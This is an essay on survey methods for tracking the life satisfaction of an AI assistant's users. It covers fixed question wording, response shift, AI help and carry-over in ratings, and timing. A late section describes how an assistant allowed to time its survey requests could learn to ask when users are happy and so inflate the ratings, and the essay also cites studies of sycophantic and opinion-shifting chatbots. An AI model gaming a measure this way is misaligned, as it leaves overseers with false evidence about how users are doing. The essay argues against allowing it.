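For an international product, it is safer to ask the overall life question first. There is one good argument for asking about separate areas of life first: it may reduce noise. *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* describes an experiment in which university students who rated those areas first gave higher overall ratings, with less spread between people. But the list of areas would also have to stay constant for years, and it may not work the same way everywhere. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found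 that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best areas of their lives, particularly when the questions about those areas came first.

### An item bank with version numbers

The practical way to keep all this fixed is an item bank, a public list of the exact questions in use. Each entry would hold the text in every language, the labels, the number range, the preamble, the recall period, the position on the form and a picture of the screen. It would also have a version number that changes whenever any part of the entry changes, and the software would store that number with every rating. The software that sends the questions should be able to send only text from the bank, so that neither a model nor a marketing department can reword a question before users see it.

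Even a small edit to a question needs a new number. In 2022 Gallup asked people in over 140 countries on how many of the last seven days they had eaten lunch or dinner with someone they knew. *Sharing meals is associated with greater wellbeing* reports that the 2023 version used "past" instead of "last" and added that family and friends counted. That addition could change answers, even though it looks like a clarification. A man who eats with his wife every evening might have answered 0 to the first version, because he wouldn't normally describe her as someone he knows, and 7 to the second.

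The life question comes first on the form, followed by the question about how capable the person feels, and then any question about AI. The invitation is also part of the order, because an email with the subject line "Your monthly AI survey" brings up AI before the person sees the life question.

Sooner or later an item will have to change, because a word has dated or a translation turns out to be wrong. The old and new versions should then run side by side for a while, with people assigned to them at random. The difference between the two averages estimates the shift that the new wording causes. If each version has $n$ respondents and ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that estimate is

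$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If σ is again 1.9, then with 2,900 people on each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05. Suppose the old version averages 6.9 and the new one 7.2 (invented figures). The analyst subtracts 0.3 from later ratings to continue the old series, which adds an uncertainty of about 0.1 points either way to every comparison across the change. The shift may also differ between groups, as Deaton and Stone found for politics, so each group with its own published trend needs its own estimate of the shift.

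The repair is awkward without an overlap, as it was for Gallup. Everyone surveyed in 2008 had heard the political questions first, so there was no unaffected half to compare them with. Gallup had to use 2009 respondents who had not heard those questions to work out how ladder scores related to two later questions about standard of living, then use that relation to estimate what the 2008 respondents would have said. The 2008 average rose from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans classed as "thriving" rose from 45.1% to 48.9%. This 0.3 correction to the average is only half the gap that the random split had shown in early 2009.

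The correction affects some conclusions more than others. Gallup reported that the broad trend was unchanged, with 2008 still the worst year. Deaton, who made a similar correction, concluded that Americans' life evaluations had not returned to their January 2008 level by the end of 2010, although they appeared to have done so in the uncorrected series. Running the old and new versions of the survey side by side for a few weeks in early 2008 would have shown how large the correction should be, at almost no cost.

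### When the words stay the same and the meaning changes

Respondents can come to interpret a question or scale differently even when its wording stays fixed. Stone (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, points out that researchers who measure people repeatedly tend to assume, usually without saying so, that everyone keeps interpreting the questions and the scale in the same way.

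*Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) divides response shift into three kinds. Recalibration is the change of internal standard already described. In Stone's example, someone may rate pain lower after childbirth because they now have a different idea of a 10. Reprioritisation is a change in values, as when someone who used to judge their life by their career starts to judge it by their friendships. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the thing being rated means to the person.

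Reconceptualisation is a particular danger for ratings of how capable people feel. In January a user may take "capable" to mean that she can write a difficult letter by herself, and by December, after a year with an assistant, that she can get the letter written. Her rating could rise from 5 to 8 while her ability to write without help declined, and both answers would be honest. Adding "without help from other people or software" to the item prevents this, though it makes the question longer. A life-satisfaction question cannot be fixed this way because it is meant to let people decide for themselves what matters.

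Answering the same questions repeatedly may change what they mean to people. Stone describes work by Knowles and colleagues (1996) in which people learned what an anxiety questionnaire was about as they went through it, and came to apply a stricter standard before calling themselves anxious. Reported anxiety would then fall even if people were as anxious as before. In monthly averages, this would look much like initial elevation, in which the first reports are higher than later ones. Knowles and colleagues saw the shift even within one sitting. It is much less certain that a single life question asked once a month has this effect, because people can learn little from one question and have four weeks to forget it.

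One common check is to ask people in December to rate their January again. If someone gave a 6 in January, gives a 7 in December, and now says January was also a 7, it may be that only her standard has changed, or she may remember January as better than it was. The check depends on memory, which an assistant may have influenced by summarising her life to her all year.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes show how people use a rating scale without relying on their memory. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), people rated short descriptions of imaginary characters on the same scale as themselves. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences in how people rated the characters showed differences in how they used the scale. King and colleagues developed the method to compare different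 people. In one case, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, but the order reversed after correcting for these differences in scale use.

The same method can compare one person's ratings from two different times. Suppose a survey describes Amy, who has lost her job and rarely sees anyone; Ben, who has a dull but steady job and two good friends; and Carla, who enjoys her work and is close to her family. A user rates her own life and then theirs, in January and again in December. The numbers in this example are invented.

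| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Her own life | 6 | 7 |
| Amy | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 |
| Carla | 8 | 9 |

Her own rating has gone up by one point. But she has become more generous to everybody, and Ben, whose life has not changed at all, has gone up by two. The correction replaces her number with her position among the characters. If $y$ is her own rating and $z_1 < z_2 < z_3$ are her ratings of Amy, Ben and Carla, her position $C$ is

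$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & y < z_1 \\ 2 & y = z_1 \\ 3 & z_1 < y < z_2 \\ 4 & y = z_2 \\ 5 & z_2 < y < z_3 \\ 6 & y = z_3 \\ 7 & y > z_3 \end{cases}$$

In January she rated herself between Ben and Carla, so $C = 5$. In December she rated herself level with Ben, so $C = 4$. Since she gave Ben a 5 in January, her December 7 equals a 5 by her January standard. Her raw rating rose by one point, but her corrected rating fell by one point.

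This works only under two assumptions, which King and his colleagues call response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that she judges the characters by the standard she uses for herself. If she has become kinder to strangers but not to herself, the correction produces a false fall in her rating. Vignette equivalence originally means that all respondents understand a vignette the same way. Here it means that she understands Ben's life in December as she did in January. If she has come to care more about friendship, Ben's two good friends may make his life look better to her. His higher rating then reflects her new values, but the correction adjusts for it as if she were using the scale more loosely.

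Respondents may also remember giving Ben a 5 and give him another 5 to be consistent, which would hide the shift that the vignettes are meant to reveal. New characters each time would avoid this but would no longer provide a fixed point. A reasonable compromise is to show the vignettes only twice a year, to a random tenth of respondents, and always after the life question so that Amy's troubles don't make respondents' own lives look better. The item bank should also hold the vignettes' text under version numbers. Since both assumptions are hard to check, the raw ratings should remain the main series, with the corrected ones published beside them.

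## Keeping the assistant out of the answer

Even if an outside organisation sends everyone the same question, people can still open the assistant in another window before they answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from limited help, such as translation, to handing the whole task to an agent, a program that can operate a browser by itself.

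The mildest case is when a user asks the assistant to explain the question. For example, she asks whether "life" includes her health, and the assistant, which has a record of her bad back, says yes. The answer is sensible, but it effectively rewords the question for her alone.

A user might ask the assistant what rating to give herself. If it has persistent memory, it can review her month and suggest a 6. Even a plain list of the month's good and bad events would influence what she recalls.

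The user may also get help she didn't ask for. If the form has a comment box, the browser may suggest completing her sentence as "I've been feeling more settled lately". If she accepts, she is unlikely to pick a 3. If she lets an agent handle her email, it may find the form and fill it in.

### How far suggestions move people

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had help from GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested continuations whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions either for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable version said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written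 alone. The favourable version moved answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical version moved them by 0.19 in the other direction. Most people did not notice the slant. Even among people who disagreed with it, only 30% thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in March 2026. Eric Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of them who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

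The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions.

All of these results concern opinions on public issues, not ratings of one's own life. People know far more about their own month than about fracking, which should make their ratings harder to sway. The researchers also made the models one-sided on purpose. But few people could say why their life satisfaction is a 6 and not a 7, so a suggestion may still change the rating easily.

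An experiment on personal conflicts comes closer to self-judgement. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its users. A label warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they thought they were. A line on the self-rating form asking people to disregard what their assistant has told them would therefore probably do little good.

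Fixed answer options alone don't prevent an assistant from influencing a rating. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. People may defer to software even about their own mood, which they know much better than faces on a screen. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) describes 12 people who wrote while a meter displayed an algorithm's supposed reading of their mood. Many made excuses for the meter when it did not match how they felt. However, the sample was very small, and excusing a wrong reading is much weaker evidence of deference than adopting it would be.

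### How often people get help

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of online research participants admitted to having used AI to answer open-ended questions. TechRound puts the sample at around 800 users of Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The 34% includes anyone who has ever used AI this way, so it is a poor guide to how many answers are affected.

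In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to any response. It had contributed to 1% of submissions, although 68% of the people had used it for at least one. The rate did not rise detectably in over three years. It may be too low, because three quarters of these people also used other chatbots, or too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week.

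In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

If the assistant helped with 1% of ratings, the average of a large group would barely change. When a share *p* of ratings involves help, and help moves those ratings by *d* points on average, the overall average moves by *p* × *d*. With *p* at 0.01 and *d* at 2 points (an invented figure), the average moves by 0.02 points.

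Comparisons between heavy and light users are more vulnerable. Of the 408 people, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that about 5.5% of these 21 people's submissions were assisted, against 0.4% for everyone else. The odds of getting help also roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. Researchers studying an assistant's effects on people will want to know how its heaviest users are doing, and those users are probably the most likely to ask it about the rating.

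Paid survey work is an imperfect guide to a monthly life rating. Answering one question takes a few seconds, so people have little to gain from help. But many users already talk to the assistant about how they feel, and they may find it natural to bring up a question about their life.

Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that automated respondents can now pass common survey checks. They still seem rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The study's detector flagged about 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and fewer than 1% elsewhere, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood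 objects that outsiders cannot check it.

Most defences against automated respondents address a different problem. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that completes a survey because a human gave it the link from one that operates inside a survey panel with no human involved. Panels look for the second kind by tracking accounts and devices over time. A user who asks an agent to fill in the monthly form has a genuine account and phone, so this tracking would find nothing wrong.

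### Precautions on the form

When people answer by tapping a number, they don't need a text box, where an AI could suggest sentences. If researchers want comments, the text box should come after the rating, when it can no longer affect the number. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, follows a similar rule. He told Science News, for *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

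Having people tap their answers doesn't stop them from asking an assistant for a number. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% included choices, ratings or exact answers. Making help inconvenient can also backfire. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy, and disabled copying and pasting for 51 of them on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of those 51 may have used AI anyway, while 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

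A short completion window would leave time to read one sentence and tap a number, but not for a long discussion with the assistant. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of 606 seconds, against 372 for the others, though the sample was so small that the gap could be due to chance. But a user can ask "What should I put?" in a few seconds, and an agent may be even quicker. A strict limit would mostly cut off slow readers, people who use screen readers and parents interrupted by a crying child. It is better to record how long people take and check whether slow answers differ from quick ones.

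Defining the question on the form removes the most innocent reason to consult the assistant, which is not knowing what the question means. A sentence under the question could read, "Include everything that matters to you, such as health, work and family." Everyone should see it, because if it were behind a button, users who tapped the button would be answering a different question from those who didn't. The definition also has to stay the same from month to month. Naming health, work and family will bring those subjects to mind. A company could test whether the definition is worth having by showing it to a random half of users, then comparing the two groups' ratings and how many users in each sought help.

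Requiring a fingerprint or face scan on the phone just before the answer would stop an agent that works unattended. The scan confirms that the phone's owner was present, but the owner may still be entering a number that the assistant suggested. A scan may also make people feel less anonymous and therefore answer less frankly, so adding one could do more harm than good while agents remain rare.

An easier measure is to state at the top of the form that only the person may answer. Xu and Malkin gave surveys to browser agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for humans. The instruction would therefore stop some agents. The assistant's maker can also block its own agent from the form, but not a rival's.

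Instructions work less reliably on people. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific users not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. They suspected four of the 50 who got no such request, but chance could easily produce that difference. Rilla and colleagues cite a paid online task in which up to 24% of participants used AI after being asked not to. Researchers usually don't catch it, either. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had prohibited AI and then either paid for or rejected the work. The researchers running those studies approved all 60.

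The last precaution is to ask people whether they had help, though they may not admit it. None of the 150 Prolific users in Xu and Malkin's survey said they had used AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested they had. Sehgal and colleagues compared a direct question with a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true without revealing which. Adding a sensitive statement to the list raises the average count by the share of people for whom it is true. The list experiment estimated that 14% had ever used AI on a Prolific study, compared with 11% from the direct question, a difference within the margin of error. So people may be fairly open about having used AI at some point, even if they are reluctant to admit using it on the form they are filling in.

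The question about help should come after the rating and distinguish between kinds of help, such as having a machine read the question aloud and having it choose the number. Sehgal and colleagues' coding offers a model because it separates help with understanding or expressing an answer from help that supplies the answer's content. Analysts can then publish the trend with and without the ratings for which people report a suggested number. If the two trends diverge during the year, or the share reporting help rises from 2% to 8% (invented figures), analysts should treat the main trend with caution.

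### People who need help to answer

Some people can't answer without help. A blind user may rely on an AI assistant to read the screen, someone with dyslexia may ask it to simplify a sentence, and a recent immigrant may ask it to translate one. If researchers reject these people's answers, the average will cover only people who read easily in the language of the form. If researchers merely discourage help, some of these people will misunderstand a question and answer it anyway.

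Many of them need the question in another form, without a conversation about it. A fixed aid can provide this. It might be a recorded reading, a tested translation, a plain-language version, a sign-language video or a page that works with an ordinary screen reader. The aid gives every user the same output, whatever they have said or done before, so it cannot bring up last month's argument with a sister. Each version belongs in the item bank. The software should keep a person's choice of aid from one month to the next, so any effect of the aid stays constant, and record any switch.

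Fixed aids will not be enough for everyone. A person with an intellectual disability may need someone to rephrase the question, and a person with severe paralysis may depend on an AI agent to operate the phone. The survey team should accept their ratings, record the kind of help they had, and analyse these ratings separately. A relative or support worker can often take the assistant's place, but this brings back the audience effect in a serious form, because someone who is unhappy at home may not want to tell the person who looks after them.

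Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, asks when researchers should treat AI help as a normal part of how people respond. For someone who talks through every decision with an assistant, rating their life without it may feel artificial. Lin answers that each study has to specify whether it is measuring the thinking of the person alone or of the person and the tool together. A rating meant to show how the assistant affects the person has to measure the person alone. Researchers who are also interested in the combination can collect assisted ratings, as long as they report them as a separate series.

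## Timing: how long after a conversation to ask

A user may answer the monthly question alone, on an outside organisation's form, and still be influenced by a conversation with the assistant that ended ten minutes earlier. The main way to reduce this carry-over is to lengthen the lag, the time between the end of the last conversation and the rating.

### Why the error can go either way

A conversation can change a person's mood, bring some facts about their life to mind, or give them something to compare their life with. Suppose a user would normally rate her satisfaction with life at 7, but has just been telling the assistant about a holiday in Lisbon. She may count the holiday as part of her life and give an 8, or compare it with the wet November she is having now and give a 6. Psychologists call it assimilation when a rating moves towards whatever the person has been thinking about, and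 contrast when it moves away.

Schwarz and Strack concluded from their review that the same event can raise or lower life satisfaction, depending on how people use it when judging their lives. Carry-over from a pleasant conversation can therefore lower a user's rating. Increases and decreases may partly cancel out across many users, but not equally every month, because what people talk about changes with the season and the news.

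### Does a passing mood change how people rate their lives?

The best-known evidence that mood affects how people rate their lives comes from two experiments that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) describes the first, in which 61 undergraduates sat in a small soundproofed room and wrote about a happy or a sad event in their lives. Writing about a sad event lowered students' satisfaction with life, but it had little effect on those who had heard that the room made people feel tense and depressed.

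In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 students, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. Those she reached on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives, unless she had first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people judge their lives partly by how they feel about them, and mistake their current mood for that feeling. If they notice that the mood has another cause, they discount it. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't* cites two other experiments that seemed to agree, in which well-being ratings rose after people found a dime on a photocopier or received a chocolate bar.

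The weather effect was suspiciously large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and notes that the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed is only about 1.5. The experiment split its 84 people into six groups of about 14, by weather and by three ways of opening the call. With groups that small and a standard deviation of 1.69, a difference must be around 1.8 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A small study that does find an effect is therefore likely to have overestimated it.

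Much larger samples have not shown the effect. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared the life satisfaction of over a million Americans, surveyed over five years, with the weather on the day of the interview, and found that most weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction. Simonsohn adds an Australian analysis of 90,000 observations in which the effect was about zero. Lucas and Lawless also found no larger effect on unusually sunny or cloudy days, which Simonsohn uses to answer the objection that only a dramatic change in the weather matters.

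Schwarz objected that his experiment was about mood, which the large weather studies did not measure. The objection is fair, and Simonsohn agrees that the results don't refute the theory. Weather barely changes most people's mood, but an hour spent discussing a divorce may change it a lot.

Psychologists have tested the effect of mood more directly in nine replications, each with between 118 and 401 people. Most found no significant effect on judgements of life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in the original studies. A single replication with 200 people in two equal groups could easily miss a difference of 0.7 points on the British life-satisfaction question, which has a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the nine replications had 2,046 participants in total, and a single experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a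 difference of 0.24 points.

So a passing mood probably moves life satisfaction by a few tenths of a point at most, and often by less. That matters little when reading a single rating, but the real change in a group's average over a year may also be only a few tenths. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* explains that specific events have more influence on feelings, while broad circumstances such as income and work have more influence on life satisfaction. A survey that asks "How do you feel right now?" therefore needs more careful timing than one that asks only about life as a whole.

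### What the chatbot studies measured, and when

Most studies of how chatbots affect people's feelings have measured those feelings during a conversation or as soon as it ended.

For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model rate the tone of users' messages in 131,484 conversations about emotional or personal needs, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), without asking users anything. In conversations with at least six user messages, the last three were on average slightly more positive than the first three. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) shows that the most common result was no change.

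The small average rise may not mean that people felt better. As Anthropic points out, people often start by describing a problem and then discuss what to do about it in more neutral words. The model also had instructions to ignore the subject and judge only how the user expressed feelings, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive.

*GenAI-DBT* (2026) gives a reason not to treat the tone of a user's text as a measure of their mood. It compared three ways of teaching mindfulness over 30 days: a web version, an ordinary chatbot, and a chatbot informed by dialectical behaviour therapy, a form of talking therapy. With the therapy-based chatbot, the average tone of people's text improved on every observed day, but their own mood ratings improved on only 65.5% of days. Mood rose by an average of 0.89 points per session day with this chatbot, 0.71 with the ordinary one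 and 0.30 with the web version, so some of the improvement probably comes from practising mindfulness rather than from having a conversation.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt immediately before and after talking to a chatbot. In a single 15-minute session, the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In a week-long study, average loneliness fell from 36.64 just before a session to 30.74 just after, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. The drop shrank over the week. Asking the same question before and after a chat makes a study's purpose rather obvious, so De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment that asked only afterwards, and again found less loneliness.

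A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found no such benefit. It randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and surveyed them on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of people's satisfaction with their relationships and sense of belonging.

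Relief that wears off between sessions would explain both results, but other explanations are possible. The trial's loneliness scale asked how often people felt a certain way, not how lonely they were at that moment. Only 155 people finished the trial, about 78 in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a lasting effect of 0.20, the size that De Freitas and colleagues found within sessions.

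The two groups did differ on one measure, wanting to connect with others. On day 7 the chatbot group scored 1.95 out of 5 and the word-game group 1.46, and on day 14 the gap was almost as large. On day 21 there was no significant difference. The questions were about needing company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so they were the most likely of the trial's measures to pick up carry-over. Participants could complete the surveys on days 7 and 14 at any time before the end of the day, so one person may have answered five minutes after chatting and another before that day's chat, almost a full day after the last one.

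The trial may have collected the data needed to check this. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each day's chat, so anyone who also has the survey times could work out each person's lag. Those lags would need cautious interpretation because participants chose when to answer. Participants also uploaded the screenshots in the weekly surveys, which would have reminded them of their chats whatever the lag.

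| Study | What it measured | When, relative to use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tone of users' messages | During the conversation |
| *GenAI-DBT* | Mood, and tone of text | Change within each session |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Loneliness | Immediately before and after each session |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Loneliness, social health, wish to connect | Any time on the survey day, from minutes to about a day after a chat |

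*Beyond Her* (2026) has a better design for separating a chatbot's immediate effects from later ones. It used ecological momentary assessment (EMA), which collects short self-reports repeatedly in daily life. For seven days, 102 people talked daily to a role-playing companion they already liked, and for fourteen days they reported their mood three times a day with emojis. They also filled in longer questionnaires before the first day, on day 7 and on day 14. The last questionnaire came a week after the required chats ended, but the participants were existing users, and some may have kept chatting by choice.

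### How quickly carry-over fades

To choose a lag with confidence, a team would need a study that asks people about their mood one, two and four hours after the same conversation, and none of these designs does that. The nearest evidence is about heart rate. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, 30 people wore a ring that recorded their pulse. Their heart rate averaged 80.7 beats per minute in the hour before a conversation, 76.4 during it and 80.4 in the hour after.

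The calming effect on the body therefore seems to last less than an hour. However, sitting down to type also slows the pulse, and people can be cheerful at any heart rate. The average during conversations covers only 107 sessions, while the averages before and after cover 290.

The mood ratings in the same study are more worrying for a survey that runs all year. In the control group, people rated their feelings about 0.1 more pleasant after a conversation than before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain grew by about 0.007 with each further session. If carry-over grows as people get used to an assistant, subtracting January's rating from December's won't remove it.

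For planning, it is convenient to assume that carry-over halves at regular intervals. If it starts at $c_0$ and has a half-life of $h$ hours, then after a lag of $L$ hours the remaining carry-over is

$$c(L) = c_0 \times 2^{-L/h}$$

In a hypothetical case where the carry-over starts at 0.4 points and halves every two hours, 0.2 points remain after two hours, 0.1 after four, and 0.05 after six. The replications on mood suggest that 0.4 is a somewhat pessimistic starting value, but a conversation can also affect a rating in other ways.

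A six-hour lag works much less well if the effect fades more slowly. With a half-life of eight hours, 0.24 points would remain after six hours, and the effect would take a full day to fall to 0.05. The effects of several conversations in a day may also add up. With a two-hour half-life, someone who talks to the assistant every two hours could have a carry-over approaching 0.8 points just after the latest chat (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 and so on), although real effects probably level off sooner.

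Carry-over from a conversation may grow before it shrinks. Schwarz and Clore argue that people rarely mistake a specific emotion for a reaction to something else, because they know what the emotion is about. Someone who is angry with her landlord blames him, but once the anger has faded into general irritability, she may no longer connect it with him and may blame her life instead. If Schwarz and Clore are right, asking half an hour after an upsetting conversation could distort the rating more than asking immediately.

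### Four ways to schedule the question

The simplest schedule is to ask when a session ends. The person has the phone in hand and will probably answer, but the carry-over from the conversation is at or near its largest. People who use the assistant more also get more chances to answer, and someone who doesn't use it for a month gives no rating that month.

A fixed time, such as ten o'clock on the first Sunday of the month, treats everyone alike and keeps the time of day constant. But the lag then depends on people's habits, which change. In January, a user might talk to the assistant only in the evening, so that her Sunday rating comes twelve hours later. By December, she might also talk to it at breakfast and rate her life an hour afterwards. With the invented figures above, carry-over rises from 0.01 to 0.28 points, so her rating goes up even though her life is the same.

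EMA studies often prompt people at random times of day. This is the right choice for measuring how people feel on average, because an hour of good mood after a chat is part of the day and should count in proportion to its length. But a rating of life as a whole is supposed to describe the month, not the last hour. Random prompts would reach heavy users soon after a conversation more often than light users, so the two groups' ratings would differ for a reason unrelated to their lives.

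A minimum lag addresses this. The form arrives no sooner than six hours, or whatever lag the team has chosen, after the last conversation.

### What a minimum lag costs

Some people hardly ever go six waking hours without using their assistant, so a strict rule tends to exclude the people whose ratings matter most. In an invented example, 80% of users are light users with an average life satisfaction of 7.0, and 20% are heavy users with an average of 6.0. The true average is 6.8. When the form is due, 90% of the light users have gone six hours without a conversation, but only 30% of the heavy users have. If only these people receive the form, the average becomes

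$$\frac{0.72 \times 7.0 + 0.06 \times 6.0}{0.78} \approx 6.92$$

The waiting rule raised the average by 0.12 points. It excluded 22% of users, and including them would have added only about 0.09 points to the average even if each had carried over the full 0.4 points, so in this case it would have been better not to wait.

Asking people to avoid the assistant for six hours before they answer would keep them in the sample, but those who depend on it for work or company would be rating their lives on an unusually difficult afternoon.

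Overnight is a better gap, because most people, even those who use an assistant all day, go six or seven hours without it while they sleep. They can fill in the form in the morning before they open the assistant. People may feel different in the morning from how they feel at night, but this matters little to a trend if the rating always comes at the same time. Some assistants send a morning briefing, which would have to arrive after the rating. Delaying it only on rating days would reveal to the assistant that a rating was due, so the briefing has to come later every day for everyone in the survey.

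A few people will still miss the morning form because they work nights or use the assistant when they can't sleep. Accepting their ratings and recording the actual lag is better than losing the data. The published results should then state how many heavy and light users answered, with the two groups weighted to match their true shares of users.

### Estimating carry-over by randomising the lag

Carry-over is hard to estimate from ratings that people give at different lags in ordinary use, because people often turn to an assistant when something has gone wrong. Those who talked to it within the past hour may be having a worse day than everyone else, which would make it look as though the conversation had lowered their ratings.

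Choosing the lag at random removes this problem, because good and bad days are then equally common at every lag. The software that sends the form picks the lag after the conversation ends. The organisation running the survey needs to know when the conversation ended, but not what was in it.

Suppose the ratings average 7.2 immediately after a conversation, 7.0 two hours later and 6.9 four hours later (invented figures). The average falls by 0.2 in the first two hours and by 0.1 in the next two, so carry-over has a half-life of two hours. If it keeps halving at that rate, the total fall will be 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on, or 0.4 points, which puts the average without carry-over at 6.8. Adding a fourth group at 24 hours would test whether the ratings settle there. A rise in the average over the first two hours would suggest that carry-over does not simply fade.

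Some people will start another conversation before the form arrives. The analyst should keep them in the group the draw assigned them to, because removing them would again remove heavy users. Their ratings will make carry-over look somewhat smaller than it is. Analysts can allow for this by reporting how often people started another conversation before the form arrived.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two lags takes about 5,700 people in each group when the standard deviation is 1.9. A study needs fewer people if each person answers at a short lag in one month and a long lag in another, in random order, because it can then compare each person's ratings with their own. If one person's ratings in different months have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), this takes about 2,300 people instead of 11,400 in two separate groups. Only these volunteers need to answer at short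 lags. Everyone else can keep the morning form, so the main series stays free of the extra carry-over.

### Why the assistant must not choose the moment

Letting the assistant decide when to ask could avoid bad moments. It may have a calendar entry showing that the user is at a funeral, or a conversation showing that she is rushing to catch a train. Well-timed prompts annoy people less and probably get more replies.

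But the same knowledge lets the assistant predict the answer. Suppose the rating a person would give varies over a month with a standard deviation of one point. If the assistant could perfectly predict the ratings at four moments in that month and asked at the best one, the rating would be about 1.03 points too high on average. Even if its predictions had a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual ratings, choosing the most promising of four moments would add about 0.3 points.

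This can happen without any intention to cheat. If people are more willing to answer when they are in a good mood, a system that learns to ask when it will get a reply will also learn to ask when people are happy. The average rating will then rise over the year as the system gets better at timing its requests. Checking the question's wording or surveying people about the form would not reveal the problem.

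Simple rules can provide most of the same consideration for people without prediction. The software can avoid sending the form at night or on public holidays, and it can let the person postpone the form by a day with one tap. People will sometimes postpone until they are in a better mood, so the survey team should record each postponement and compare postponed ratings with on-time ones.

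## What repeated measurement does to the answers

In December a user will be answering her form for the twelfth time, and that alone may change her answers, even if an outside organisation sends the form, the wording stays the same, and nobody has timed it to get a higher rating. Psychologists call this measurement reactivity, which means that asking people about something changes either the thing itself or how they report it. It is the term $m_t$ in the additive model.

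Asking people to rate their lives can change how they live. Someone who does it every month may notice that she gives a 5 whenever she has seen nobody, and start calling her brother on Sundays. Her higher rating is then accurate, but it still misleads the company, because the survey is supposed to represent all users, including those who never receive the form and so aren't prompted to make such changes.

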